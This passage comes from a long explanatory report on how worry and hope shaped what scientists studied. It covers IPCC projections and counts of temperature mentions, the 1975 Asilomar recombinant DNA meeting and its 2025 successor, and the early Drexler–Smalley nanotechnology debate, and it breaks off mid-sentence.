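They argue that scientists value restraint and dispassion, so a dramatic result, which arouses emotion, feels improper to them, and they demand more evidence for it. They also argue that scientists fear being accused of crying wolf. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of causing panic for political reasons, and a NASA spokesman said that it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses about the future climate were often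 bleaker than those in IPCC reports.

Fear of political attack can't be the whole explanation, because geologists behaved similarly over a question that no industry or government cared about. In the 1980s, many of them resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

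Caution affected what the IPCC's 2007 report included as well as what it predicted. New observations had shown that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models suggested. The report left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice and projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, though it could have given a rough estimate of the effect or presented its figures as a probable minimum. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the evidence they had, which may well be true, since the alternative methods were new and had not yet passed peer review. The case also shows that an assessment can differ from a research agenda, since glaciologists were studying the ice sheet intensively when the IPCC left the problem out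 of its summary.

The general pattern is disputed. Brysse and colleagues gathered only a few comparisons, and these use much of the same data, with sea level appearing repeatedly. *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, published by Science Feedback, reviews a newspaper article that made a stronger version of the claim. In that review, the climate researcher Alexis Berg replied that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

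Newer evidence suggests that this caution can be lost when findings are summarised. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which its lead authors produce with governments, leaned towards the more severe end of the technical evidence, and newspapers leaned further still. They stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepted and mostly emphasised the larger numbers. This does not contradict Brysse and colleagues, who compared predictions with later outcomes, because a summary can be more dramatic than the technical text behind it even if that text is too mild.

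### Counting degrees

None of this directly measures which futures climate scientists study. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this by counting how often each temperature written in the form "3°C" appeared in the IPCC's fifth assessment and its later special reports. They compared these counts with the probability of each amount of warming, using a published estimate of how the climate responds to different concentrations of carbon dioxide.

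At 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a level that many scenarios pass by 2100, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but made up just over 10 per cent of the temperature mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10 per cent and made up less than 1 per cent. More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C. The real gap may be wider, because many of the high numbers were not about global warming. For example, one of the three mentions of 8°C in the report on climate impacts referred to the temperature that suits salmon.

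However, the result depends on the assumptions. A special report on 1.5°C, which the IPCC published at the request of governments, inflated the count for that temperature. Jehn and colleagues found that the mentions and the probabilities roughly overlap if that report is left out and 550 parts per million is assumed. They noted that the policies governments had already announced would lead to about 550. They treated the mismatch as a starting point for discussion and did not claim to have proved a gap in research.

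*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) extended the count to all six assessments, with about 11,000 temperature mentions. The first four assessments mentioned warming above and below 2°C about equally. The fifth shifted strongly towards 2°C. In the sixth, only 14 per cent of mentions were above 2°C, while 49 per cent were of 1.5°C. Leaving out the special report lowered the 1.5°C share only to 45 per cent.

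Climate scientists may have changed which levels of warming they wrote about because governments changed their targets, a simpler explanation than scientists becoming more hopeful or more afraid of sounding dramatic. Governments formally adopted the goal of limiting warming to 2°C in 2010, a few years before the fifth assessment, and added the goal of trying for 1.5°C in 2015, before the sixth. The warming levels that scientists wrote about changed in the same order as those that governments asked about. Jehn and colleagues also think that the 2015 Paris Agreement is the likely cause. The 2021 article had suggested that a preference for least drama might contribute as well, but dispassion is an old norm in science, and it is hard to see why it would have had this effect only from the fifth assessment onwards.

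Another objection is that the counts may have missed much of the research on high warming, because climate scientists often name an emissions scenario instead of a temperature. The best-known scenario, RCP8.5, assumes very high emissions and leads to about 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century. When Jehn posted the 2022 article on an online forum, an anonymous reader pointed out that most research on climate impacts used RCP8.5, and concluded that the literature was too pessimistic. Jehn and colleagues replied that they had counted scenarios too. Mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by about 10 per cent between the fifth and sixth assessments, much less than the shift in temperatures.

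Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), worried that still more work on catastrophes would crowd out work on likelier futures. In the IPCC's two most recent reports on impacts, the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 and its successor accounted for roughly half of all mentions of scenarios, although many researchers now consider emissions that high implausible. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting mentions of scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A scenario specifies only what people emit. A study can use RCP8.5 to estimate a fall in crop yields without asking whether several harvests might fail at once, or what governments would do if they did.

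Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, took a position between the two in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios*. He thought that there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and colleagues had recognised, but that these studies tended to cover direct effects and leave out the chains of further damage. The most reasonable reading of the counts seems to be that climate scientists have studied extreme emissions a great deal but extreme consequences much less.

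Practical constraints explain the popularity of the climate scenario RCP8.5 better than fear does. Climate models take a lot of computing time, so modelling centres around the world agree to run the same small set of scenarios. Researchers who study crops or coral reefs then use the available results. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, researchers designed RCP8.5 in 2011 to represent the high end of futures without climate policy, at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then published. Some later papers wrongly called it "business as usual", as though it were the expected outcome. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, blame a failure of scientific self-correction.

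Neither side in this dispute measured how climate scientists feel. Someone could attribute a focus on 1.5°C in the reports to scientists' fear of sounding alarmist, or a focus on RCP8.5 to their alarm. Because it is so easy to explain either result by emotion, these explanations aren't worth much without separate evidence of what the scientists felt.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what the field has neglected. In the discussion of the 2022 article, one of its authors said the gap was mainly between 2 and 3.5°C of warming. Burgess and colleagues wanted more attention to plausible futures, and their example of a plausible high-emissions scenario leads to between 2.1 and 3.5°C by 2100. The world is now heading for 2.5 to 3°C, according to Detlef van Vuuren, who led much of the work on the scenarios. So the range that both sides want scientists to study more is also the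 most likely one. It may have received less attention partly because it is neither what governments hope for nor what people fear most, but the targets and standard scenarios would have had the same effect regardless of anyone's feelings.

Some of this will change with the next round of research. In April 2026 van Vuuren and colleagues published seven new scenarios for climate modellers, and McSweeney and colleagues report that the range is narrower at both ends. The highest scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100, and even in the lowest, warming peaks at about 1.7°C. The designers removed the highest-emission pathways because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly than RCP8.5 assumed. They removed the lowest because emissions had not fallen fast enough.

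## What did worry lead recombinant DNA researchers to study, and what did they leave out?

The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 taped their arguments, and historians and journalists have since interviewed many of them. We can therefore compare what the field's founders said they feared with what they studied and what they left out.

The controversy began with an experiment that nobody carried out. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, hoped to study how genes work in mammals by using a monkey virus, SV40, to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. In December 1970 a new graduate student, Janet Mertz, began a related project. She planned to put SV40 genes into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which would copy them each time it divided.

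SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Mertz described her plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might get into people's guts and give them cancer. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the NIH's director from 1975 to 1981.

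That same month, out of fear for the public, Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to two leading journals about experiments that scientists perhaps should not do. In *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), Pollack explains that they never sent it because they thought James Watson, the laboratory's director, might retaliate.

Berg at first found the objection outrageous, but after talking to colleagues, lawyers and philosophers, he had postponed the experiment by the end of 1971. In a recording included in Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), he says there was no hard data, but he could not convince himself that there was no risk. He would have accepted a danger to himself alone, but doubted that it was his "prerogative" to accept it for others. No funder or regulator had told him to stop, so concern about infection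 is the most plausible reason for the delay.

Mertz's fears went further. In the Distillations podcast *An Absolute Good?* (2025), she says she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". A course at MIT had also made her worry that others would use such methods to alter people's genes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she told Berg she would not continue, and quotes her as saying that scientists "shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering". But in the podcast she remembers being distressed that other people had halted a good project. Both accounts may be true, but her recollections are no more reliable about her feelings in 1971 than Watson's memoir is about his in 1953.

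### Excitement and alarm

Berg's group joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube in 1971, but never put the result into a living cell. The method was slow and needed several enzymes. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found a much easier one. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, then used it on plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy and exchange. They joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the hybrid. Boyer later said the result brought tears to his eyes.

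In June 1973 Boyer described the work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Later that day, two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the dangers. The next morning, those still at the meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the problem. In a public letter, Singer and Söll wrote that the technique might advance knowledge and relieve disease, but might also produce organisms "of unpredictable nature".

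Often the same person felt both excitement and alarm. In November 1973 Mertz, who had given up recombinant DNA work, wrote to a colleague about an experiment by John Morrow, another of Berg's students, with Boyer and Cohen. They had got bacteria to copy frog DNA. "Think of the possibilities," she wrote. Meanwhile, scientists were phoning Berg to ask for materials, and some described what he called "some kind of a horror experiment" without having thought about the hazards. The zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb describes the researchers in *Money and murder* (2025) as both excited by the possibilities and terrified of creating new diseases. This doesn't fit the affect heuristic well, since people who rely on it should see less benefit in something that frightens them.

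Berg chaired the Academy's committee, which met at MIT in April 1974. He recalled one member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July, 11 scientists, including Berg, Watson, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. It also asked them to postpone joining the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The letter called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that scientists universally observed this moratorium.

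A signature is weak evidence of fear, though. In one account that Fredrickson repeats, Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the MIT meeting. He was concerned that the committee would single out his field for restrictions, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Three working groups had prepared proposals. The group on plasmids wanted detailed restrictions on many kinds of experiment. The group on animal viruses thought most work could resume under existing guidelines for moderately risky tumour viruses. Only one member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, wanted researchers to wait for safer ways of carrying the DNA. The third group, on the DNA of animals and other higher organisms, put experiments that copied random pieces of an animal's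 DNA in the highest risk class.

The virus specialists may have been less worried because they knew viruses well, or because they had the most work to lose. Most people at the meeting had little experience with dangerous microbes. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes an interview in which Zinder said that most early researchers in the field had "very little microbiological training". When the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which members of the plasmid group had handled germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience.

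Many scientists at Asilomar were excited. Alexander Capron, a law professor, stood near the only payphone and listened to them call their laboratories, describe what they had just heard and say, in his words, "as soon as I get back, let's get going". He remembers almost no talk of limits among ordinary participants. Victor McElheny, who covered the meeting for *The New York Times*, remembers an "anguished week" in which young scientists turned pale as they imagined losing their careers. Michael Rogers of *Rolling Stone* thought that people worried mainly about whose research would suffer. If these memories are right, many participants feared what the rules would do to their work more than they feared the microbes.

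By Wednesday evening there was still no agreement. Singer and her husband Daniel, a lawyer, had privately asked Capron to challenge the scientists. Capron told them that freedom of thought gave them no right to injure people, and that they were "not competent" to decide how much risk the benefits justified. Another lawyer, Roger Dworkin, explained that an accident could lead to a "multi-million dollar lawsuit". The organisers then stayed up most of the night writing a statement.

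On Thursday morning an overwhelming majority backed a proposal by the biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people, including Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, opposed the full statement. The NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976.

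### Containment and safer bacteria

Worry led molecular biologists to work on a new set of problems. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the Asilomar statement called for containment to be an essential part of an experiment's design and to match the estimated risk. Physical containment, which meant keeping organisms inside the laboratory, had four levels, ranging from ordinary careful practice to specially built, sealed laboratories. Putting frog genes into bacteria was near the bottom of the scale, and putting cancer genes into a human virus was near the top.

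These precautions were useful even if recombinant DNA was harmless, because many molecular biologists handled viruses on open benches and moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths. Grace notes that Berg and the geneticist George Church later considered the improvement in laboratory safety one of Asilomar's most important results.

Biological containment, a newer idea, meant weakening the bacteria, or the plasmids and viruses that carried DNA into them, so that they could not live outside the laboratory. Brenner told the meeting that anything that escaped should ideally undergo "instant death with high probability", and that any survivors should be unable to grow, multiply or regain those abilities. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, later developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that could not make a chemical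 it needed for its cell wall. The human body does not make that chemical either, so without a supply from the laboratory, the cells would burst as they grew.

If an accident released a billion bacteria and only one in 100 million could survive outside the lab, about ten would survive. This is why the guidelines combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers.

Biological containment appealed both to people who feared an epidemic and to people who wanted to get back to work. Overnight on the Tuesday, a group of specialists in a bacterial virus called lambda designed a safer version of it on paper. But the safer organisms did not exist yet, and Cohen complained that the talk about them had the tone of "let's wait for the Messiah".

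### Tests of the danger

Researchers also tried to find out whether the dangers were real. In January 1973, Berg had organised an earlier meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses. Experts there reviewed the evidence and found no case in which a known virus had caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. Lewis said that he and his colleagues felt less concerned afterwards. Berg then tested his own staff for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed, and none reported any illness.

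Researchers also tested the bacteria. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been growing in cultures since the 1920s and might no longer survive well in people. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, studied what happened when people swallowed it. They told the 1975 meeting that the strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

The best-known test used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice and infects them very easily. In the late 1970s Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH put a single copy of its DNA into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected others, and none became infected. But when they injected mice with bacterial viruses that carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, some became infected, though far less readily than with polyoma itself. The test was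 reassuring about the fear that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could infect animals with it, but it could not rule out danger from every other combination of genes.

Such tests were hard to do early on because, as Fredrickson points out, scientists had banned the experiments that could have shown whether the ban was necessary.

### Switching to safer experiments

Worry also led some researchers to choose different experiments. Yi argues that Berg's group gave Cohen and Boyer an opening to develop the technique with bacterial plasmids when it stopped working towards copying tumour-virus genes in bacteria. Morrow had watched Mertz abandon her project, and chose frog DNA partly because it was much less likely to raise safety concerns. Mertz moved to England after her doctorate to learn other methods.

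The rules had a similar effect after 1976. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, wanted to use bacteria to make human insulin. The NIH guidelines required the highest level of containment for work with the natural human gene. Genentech instead paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Arthur Riggs, one of the scientists involved, said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". In December 1977 Genentech announced that this approach had produced another human hormone, somatostatin, in bacteria, and it produced insulin in 1978.

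These cases are better evidence than a match between a field's mood and its agenda, because they show what researchers had planned before they changed course. But not all of them show the effect of fear. Mertz was worried about what her work might do. Boyer chose the artificial gene to avoid needing an expensive laboratory and to beat his competitors, and someone who had never worried about recombinant DNA would have had the same reasons.

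### How the worry faded

Worry fell largely because of new evidence. In 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Biologists also discovered that many genes in higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria usually can't make proteins from those genes in their natural form. In February 1978 Berg drafted, but never published, a new version of his 1974 letter. He wrote that scientists had by then published more than 250 studies that used recombinant DNA, with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment".

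The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and a year later it made the rules voluntary.

Watson changed his mind long before this evidence arrived. At the 1973 meeting, he objected when a Yale scientist said that five or ten deaths might be "a small price" for progress against cancer. He signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, but by February 1975 he wanted to end the pause without the strict rules that the plasmid group had proposed. Singer asked him what had changed since July, but the tapes contain no reply from him. "We can't even measure the fucking risks," he said. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist and an organiser of the 1975 meeting, drew the opposite lesson from the same lack of data, saying of the 1974 letter that "ignorance led to fear."

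Watson probably changed his mind more because the pause delayed research than because of the size of the danger. He had suggested holding the 1975 meeting, partly to limit the delay. In 1977 he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". He may have been partly right, but he was also trying to get rid of the rules.

Berg's doubts came later and concerned the public reaction. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month halt to some experiments at Harvard and MIT, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg spent much of his time at hearings. In March 1977 an interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. He answered that it had been right at the time, but that he could not say what he would do if he faced the choice again. In a letter to a senator, he called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous".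 His distress was probably as great as at any time since 1971, but he now feared for the research.

The mood in some laboratories had changed even more. Open worry about safety had been a mark of responsibility a few years earlier, but it had become slightly embarrassing, at least among researchers in a hurry. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period reported that among the young scientists racing to copy the insulin gene, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In early 1977 a researcher in a neighbouring laboratory used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His group continued to study the results for some weeks after discovering the error, and eventually destroyed the bacteria.

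### What the organisers left out

When Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting, he told participants not to discuss certain subjects. Yi names two, the genetic engineering of humans and military use of the technique. Cobb says in the Distillations podcast that Baltimore also ruled out commercial applications, but in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) writes only that the idea of making money "merely hovered in the air". So it is unclear whether the organisers formally excluded commerce or just left it off the programme.

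According to Yi, Baltimore excluded human genetic engineering because it raised ethical and political questions that could obscure the technical discussion. The organisers also excluded biological weapons, saying that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with them. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) calls this a pretext. In that account, the organisers knew that many participants were concerned about biological warfare, but expected the subject to provoke alarmist overreactions.

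Decades later, Berg said the choice had been deliberate, because there was too little time and it was "premature to consider applications that were so speculative". The urgent question was whether the experiments would make people ill.

The historian Susan Wright gives a more political explanation. In an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, she says the meeting's purpose was to support a decision already made, that the NIH, which funded most of the research, would develop voluntary safety controls. She thinks it was therefore "essential" for the organisers to exclude the most fundamental questions, about military, industrial and medical uses. The sequence of events fits her explanation quite well, since the 1974 letter had asked the NIH to set up a committee and write guidelines, and the committee was ready to adopt the meeting's statement within a day.

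Cobb is most critical of the silence about weapons. The Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and he writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. But he doubts a wider debate would have achieved much. He says in the podcast that scientists would have "talked crap" because they have no training in ethics or politics.

In 2000, one of the few non-scientists from the original Asilomar meeting brought many of its leaders back there. He recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they agreed the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety. They had an interest in that conclusion, since the meeting had become part of their reputations. Still, the scientists had barely managed to agree about safety before the final lunch, and discussing eugenics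 and war would probably not have made agreement easier.

Berg's explanation is only partly convincing. The organisers had chosen to keep the meeting short, and they filled much of the first three days with technical talks. Capron asked at the time why the scientists had spent so long on sessions "far removed from the immediate task at hand". Human genetic engineering was indeed a distant prospect in 1975, but commercial use was closer. In May 1974 *The New York Times* had described bacteria that might produce insulin, and Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique that November.

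### Infection, regulation or impatience?

Fear of infection explains the early events best. It accounts for Berg's decision in 1971, the experiments that the 1974 letter singled out, and the work on weakened bacteria. It also explains why the organisers left out human genetic engineering, since altering a person's genes would not start an epidemic. But it does not explain why they left out biological weapons and commercial use. Anyone afraid of new diseases had reason to discuss people who might create them on purpose, and the moratorium covered the transfer of toxin genes into harmless bacteria, which is close to making a weapon. Commercial use should have worried them too, because companies would grow bacteria in large quantities and the NIH could impose conditions only on the scientists it funded.

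If the researchers at the meeting feared only accidents in research laboratories, that would explain why they didn't discuss weapons, but not why they ignored companies, whose laboratories could have accidents too.

Fear of outside control would explain all three omissions, since talk of biological warfare, designer babies or profits could easily have brought in politicians. There is good evidence that the participants had this fear. Lederberg warned on the second day that the proposals might end up "crystallizing into legislation". Capron recalls the lawyers warning the scientists that others would step in if the scientists did not act carefully themselves (Michigan Public, 2025).

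Fear of being sued may have helped produce the final agreement, because the lawyers' session shook people just before the vote. But it doesn't explain the exclusions well, because Baltimore had announced them two days earlier.

The wish to resume the science would also explain all three omissions. A safety problem might have a technical solution within days, but a dispute about eugenics could go on for years. The calls from the payphone and the vote to end the pause show how strong this wish was. But that wish doesn't explain why so many scientists accepted strict rules. The proposals restricted some of their own experiments to special laboratories that hardly anyone had. Someone who only wanted to get back to work would have sided with Watson, and very few did. The organisers had also asked speakers to play down the benefits of the research, which would be odd if their only aim was to restart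 it.

We can't tell from the exclusions whether the scientists feared regulation or were impatient, because a law banning the experiments would also have caused the longest delay. Berg's silence about the Stanford patent is more informative. He learned of the application a few weeks before the meeting and, according to Cobb, was furious. Telling the participants would have taken only a few minutes, but it would have made the scientists look as though they were writing rules for a technique that could make some of them rich. Yi agrees that Berg worried that publicity might derail the discussion of safety. This suggests that he feared how outsiders would react, although the news might also have started a quarrel among the scientists and delayed an agreement.

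Fear of infection probably put safety on the agenda, while concern about politicians and delay helped to keep other subjects off it. It is harder to tell how much of that concern was emotional. The organisers could have calmly predicted that a debate about weapons would lead to a bad law, and planned the same programme. Wright's explanation doesn't require fear. The NIH could attach safety rules to its grants, but it had no authority over armies or private companies, so participants in a meeting designed to advise the NIH had little reason to discuss them.

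### Left off the programme, or neglected?

Berg and Richard Roblin, two of the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, knew the subject of human genetic engineering well but chose not to discuss it there. Scientists had been raising concerns about genetic engineering for years. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro, who had just isolated a bacterial gene at Harvard, publicly warned that others might misuse such work. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the debate had spread among scientists and into medical magazines by the early 1970s. Berg corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts how Berg and about 80 others at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 stayed up until midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. Roblin had co-written an article on gene therapy before the Asilomar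 meeting.

Researchers also considered commercial uses. In 1969, a Stanford student, Peter Lobban, proposed using bacteria to make human hormones, and Boyer founded Genentech a year after the meeting. Researchers gave much less attention to how to regulate companies. Critics pointed out at a 1976 NIH hearing that the planned guidelines would not apply to work without government funding. Stanford said it would require companies licensing its patent to follow the guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that this controlled how people used the technique.

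The 1975 Asilomar meeting largely did not examine how to stop recombinant DNA from making biological weapons worse. Informed people certainly considered such weapons important by then, and the Soviet Union was secretly working on them. Cobb considers the omission one of the meeting's most serious. But Baltimore later told Grace's project that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. If he is right, the omission did less damage than Cobb suggests, though the organisers couldn't have known that at the time.

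The guest list created other gaps. The organisers never declared ecology off limits, but they mostly invited molecular biologists, who naturally discussed their own field. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the final statement, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". Anderson thought there were too few experts on infectious disease.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

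In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar". This time the organisers included biological weapons and other research on dangerous germs. The other main subjects were artificial intelligence in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and public involvement. Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* also lists the "bioeconomic framing" of biotechnology, so economic questions were formally included too. Social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities took part.

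The participants finally spent several hours on ecology. They discussed how to measure the environmental risks of genetically modified organisms, and someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this. According to Cobb, who was there, the answer was no.

Human genetic engineering was still missing. Cobb notes that a series of international summits had already dealt with changes to human embryos. Participants also said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though the organisers had explicitly raised the subject. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who criticises such experiments, complains that the participants agreed about "mirror life" (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules), which may be a decade away, but not about altered viruses that already exist.

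The broader programme produced no single agreement. Participants instead published 27 statements, each needing the support of only about 30 people. This is some evidence for the view that the 1975 meeting succeeded because it was narrow, although its participants also had to end a moratorium and hold a vote. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who attended both meetings, was disappointed that the later one had no clear agenda.

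There was outside pressure again. The Trump administration was cutting science funding, and Paul Friedrichs, a former White House official, asked participants to be careful about how they discussed risk. Wain-Hobson quotes him urging those drafting statements "to highlight the promise of these technologies".

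## How did hope and fear affect what nanotechnology researchers studied?

K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s as a name for molecular manufacturing, the idea that made the field famous. By 2003 the US government had a nanotechnology research programme worth billions of dollars, but hardly any of the money went directly to molecular manufacturing. Drexler and his allies blamed fear of bad publicity, while his critics said that the machines he described could not work.

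### Abundance and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler developed a suggestion by the physicist Richard Feynman, who in 1959 had imagined factories building ever smaller factories until they could make things with atomic precision. Drexler's version relied on "assemblers", robots about the size of bacteria. An assembler would position reactive molecules so that they bonded only where a designer wanted. It could also copy itself. If every assembler made one copy an hour, a single assembler would become more than a billion in 30 hours, and together they could build large objects cheaply.

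According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler expected nanotechnology to bring pollution-free manufacturing, the settlement of the solar system and "something approaching immortality". But machines that can multiply inside a factory might also multiply outside it. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts called this scenario grey goo.

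Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, describes his warning about grey goo as a precaution. He says he sketched a worst case because he worried that the public would be too enamoured of the benefits to think about the risks. Paul Berg had postponed his virus experiment because of the danger, but Drexler argued that the potential for abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to pursue nanotechnology research vigorously. A founder who forecasts disaster may therefore respond by pursuing the dangerous research or by avoiding it.

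The hopeful side of Drexler's book drew people into the field. Richard Smalley, a chemist who later became Drexler's best-known critic, told Drexler in 2003 that reading it in 1991 "was the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". This is unusually direct evidence, since Smalley had little reason by then to flatter Drexler. But Smalley had already helped discover fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, so the book may have changed his goals more than the materials he studied.

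Other researchers made smaller changes to what they studied. Drexler (2006) recalls in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that people who studied thin coatings or small particles attracted far more interest once they called their work nanotechnology. Some ecologists also relabeled their work when funding became available for ecosystem services.

### Bill Joy's calm and alarm

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that the book gave him "a sense of calm". Since the progress it described seemed to be coming anyway, he wrote, "I didn't feel pressed to solve so many problems in the present", and it made little sense to stay up all night working. His account suggests that hope can weaken the urge to work on a problem, but he was remembering his feelings more than a decade later and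 didn't name any project he had dropped.

Joy became alarmed about nanotechnology after he changed his mind about how soon it would work. Around 1990, physicists had persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. Then in 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic parts made from single molecules were now practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He now thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, which turned out to be wrong. He also thought a laboratory accident with them could destroy life on Earth.

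Joy's essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Markoff (2000), a technology journalist, described him as breaking ranks with a "customarily optimistic" industry. The timing was awkward for nanoscientists because Congress had not yet approved the first budget for the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which President Clinton had proposed in January to fund and coordinate federal research.

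### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, a Rice University researcher who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996, was the NNI's leading scientific champion. In September 2001 he attacked assemblers in a *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. He wrote that "the simple answer" to how soon people would see Drexler's robots "is never."

Smalley's argument, in excerpts that Finney (2001) posted to an online mailing list, starts from the fact that a bond between two atoms depends on the exact positions of all the other atoms nearby. A robot adding one atom would therefore have to control the surrounding atoms too. In a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Smalley had estimated that as many as 20 atoms may be critically involved in a reaction. Each can move in three directions, which makes 60 motions to control.

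If the robot needs a separate finger for every atom, the fingers will not fit, because they are themselves made of atoms and the reaction happens in a space about one nanometre wide. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem was that the atoms in a finger would bond to the atom they were carrying, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right place.

In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published Drexler's open letter in reply, along with three further letters between the two men. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together and need no fingers to hold them. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until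 they collide, whereas the conveyors in Drexler's design would keep reactive molecules apart until they met at the right place and angle, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.

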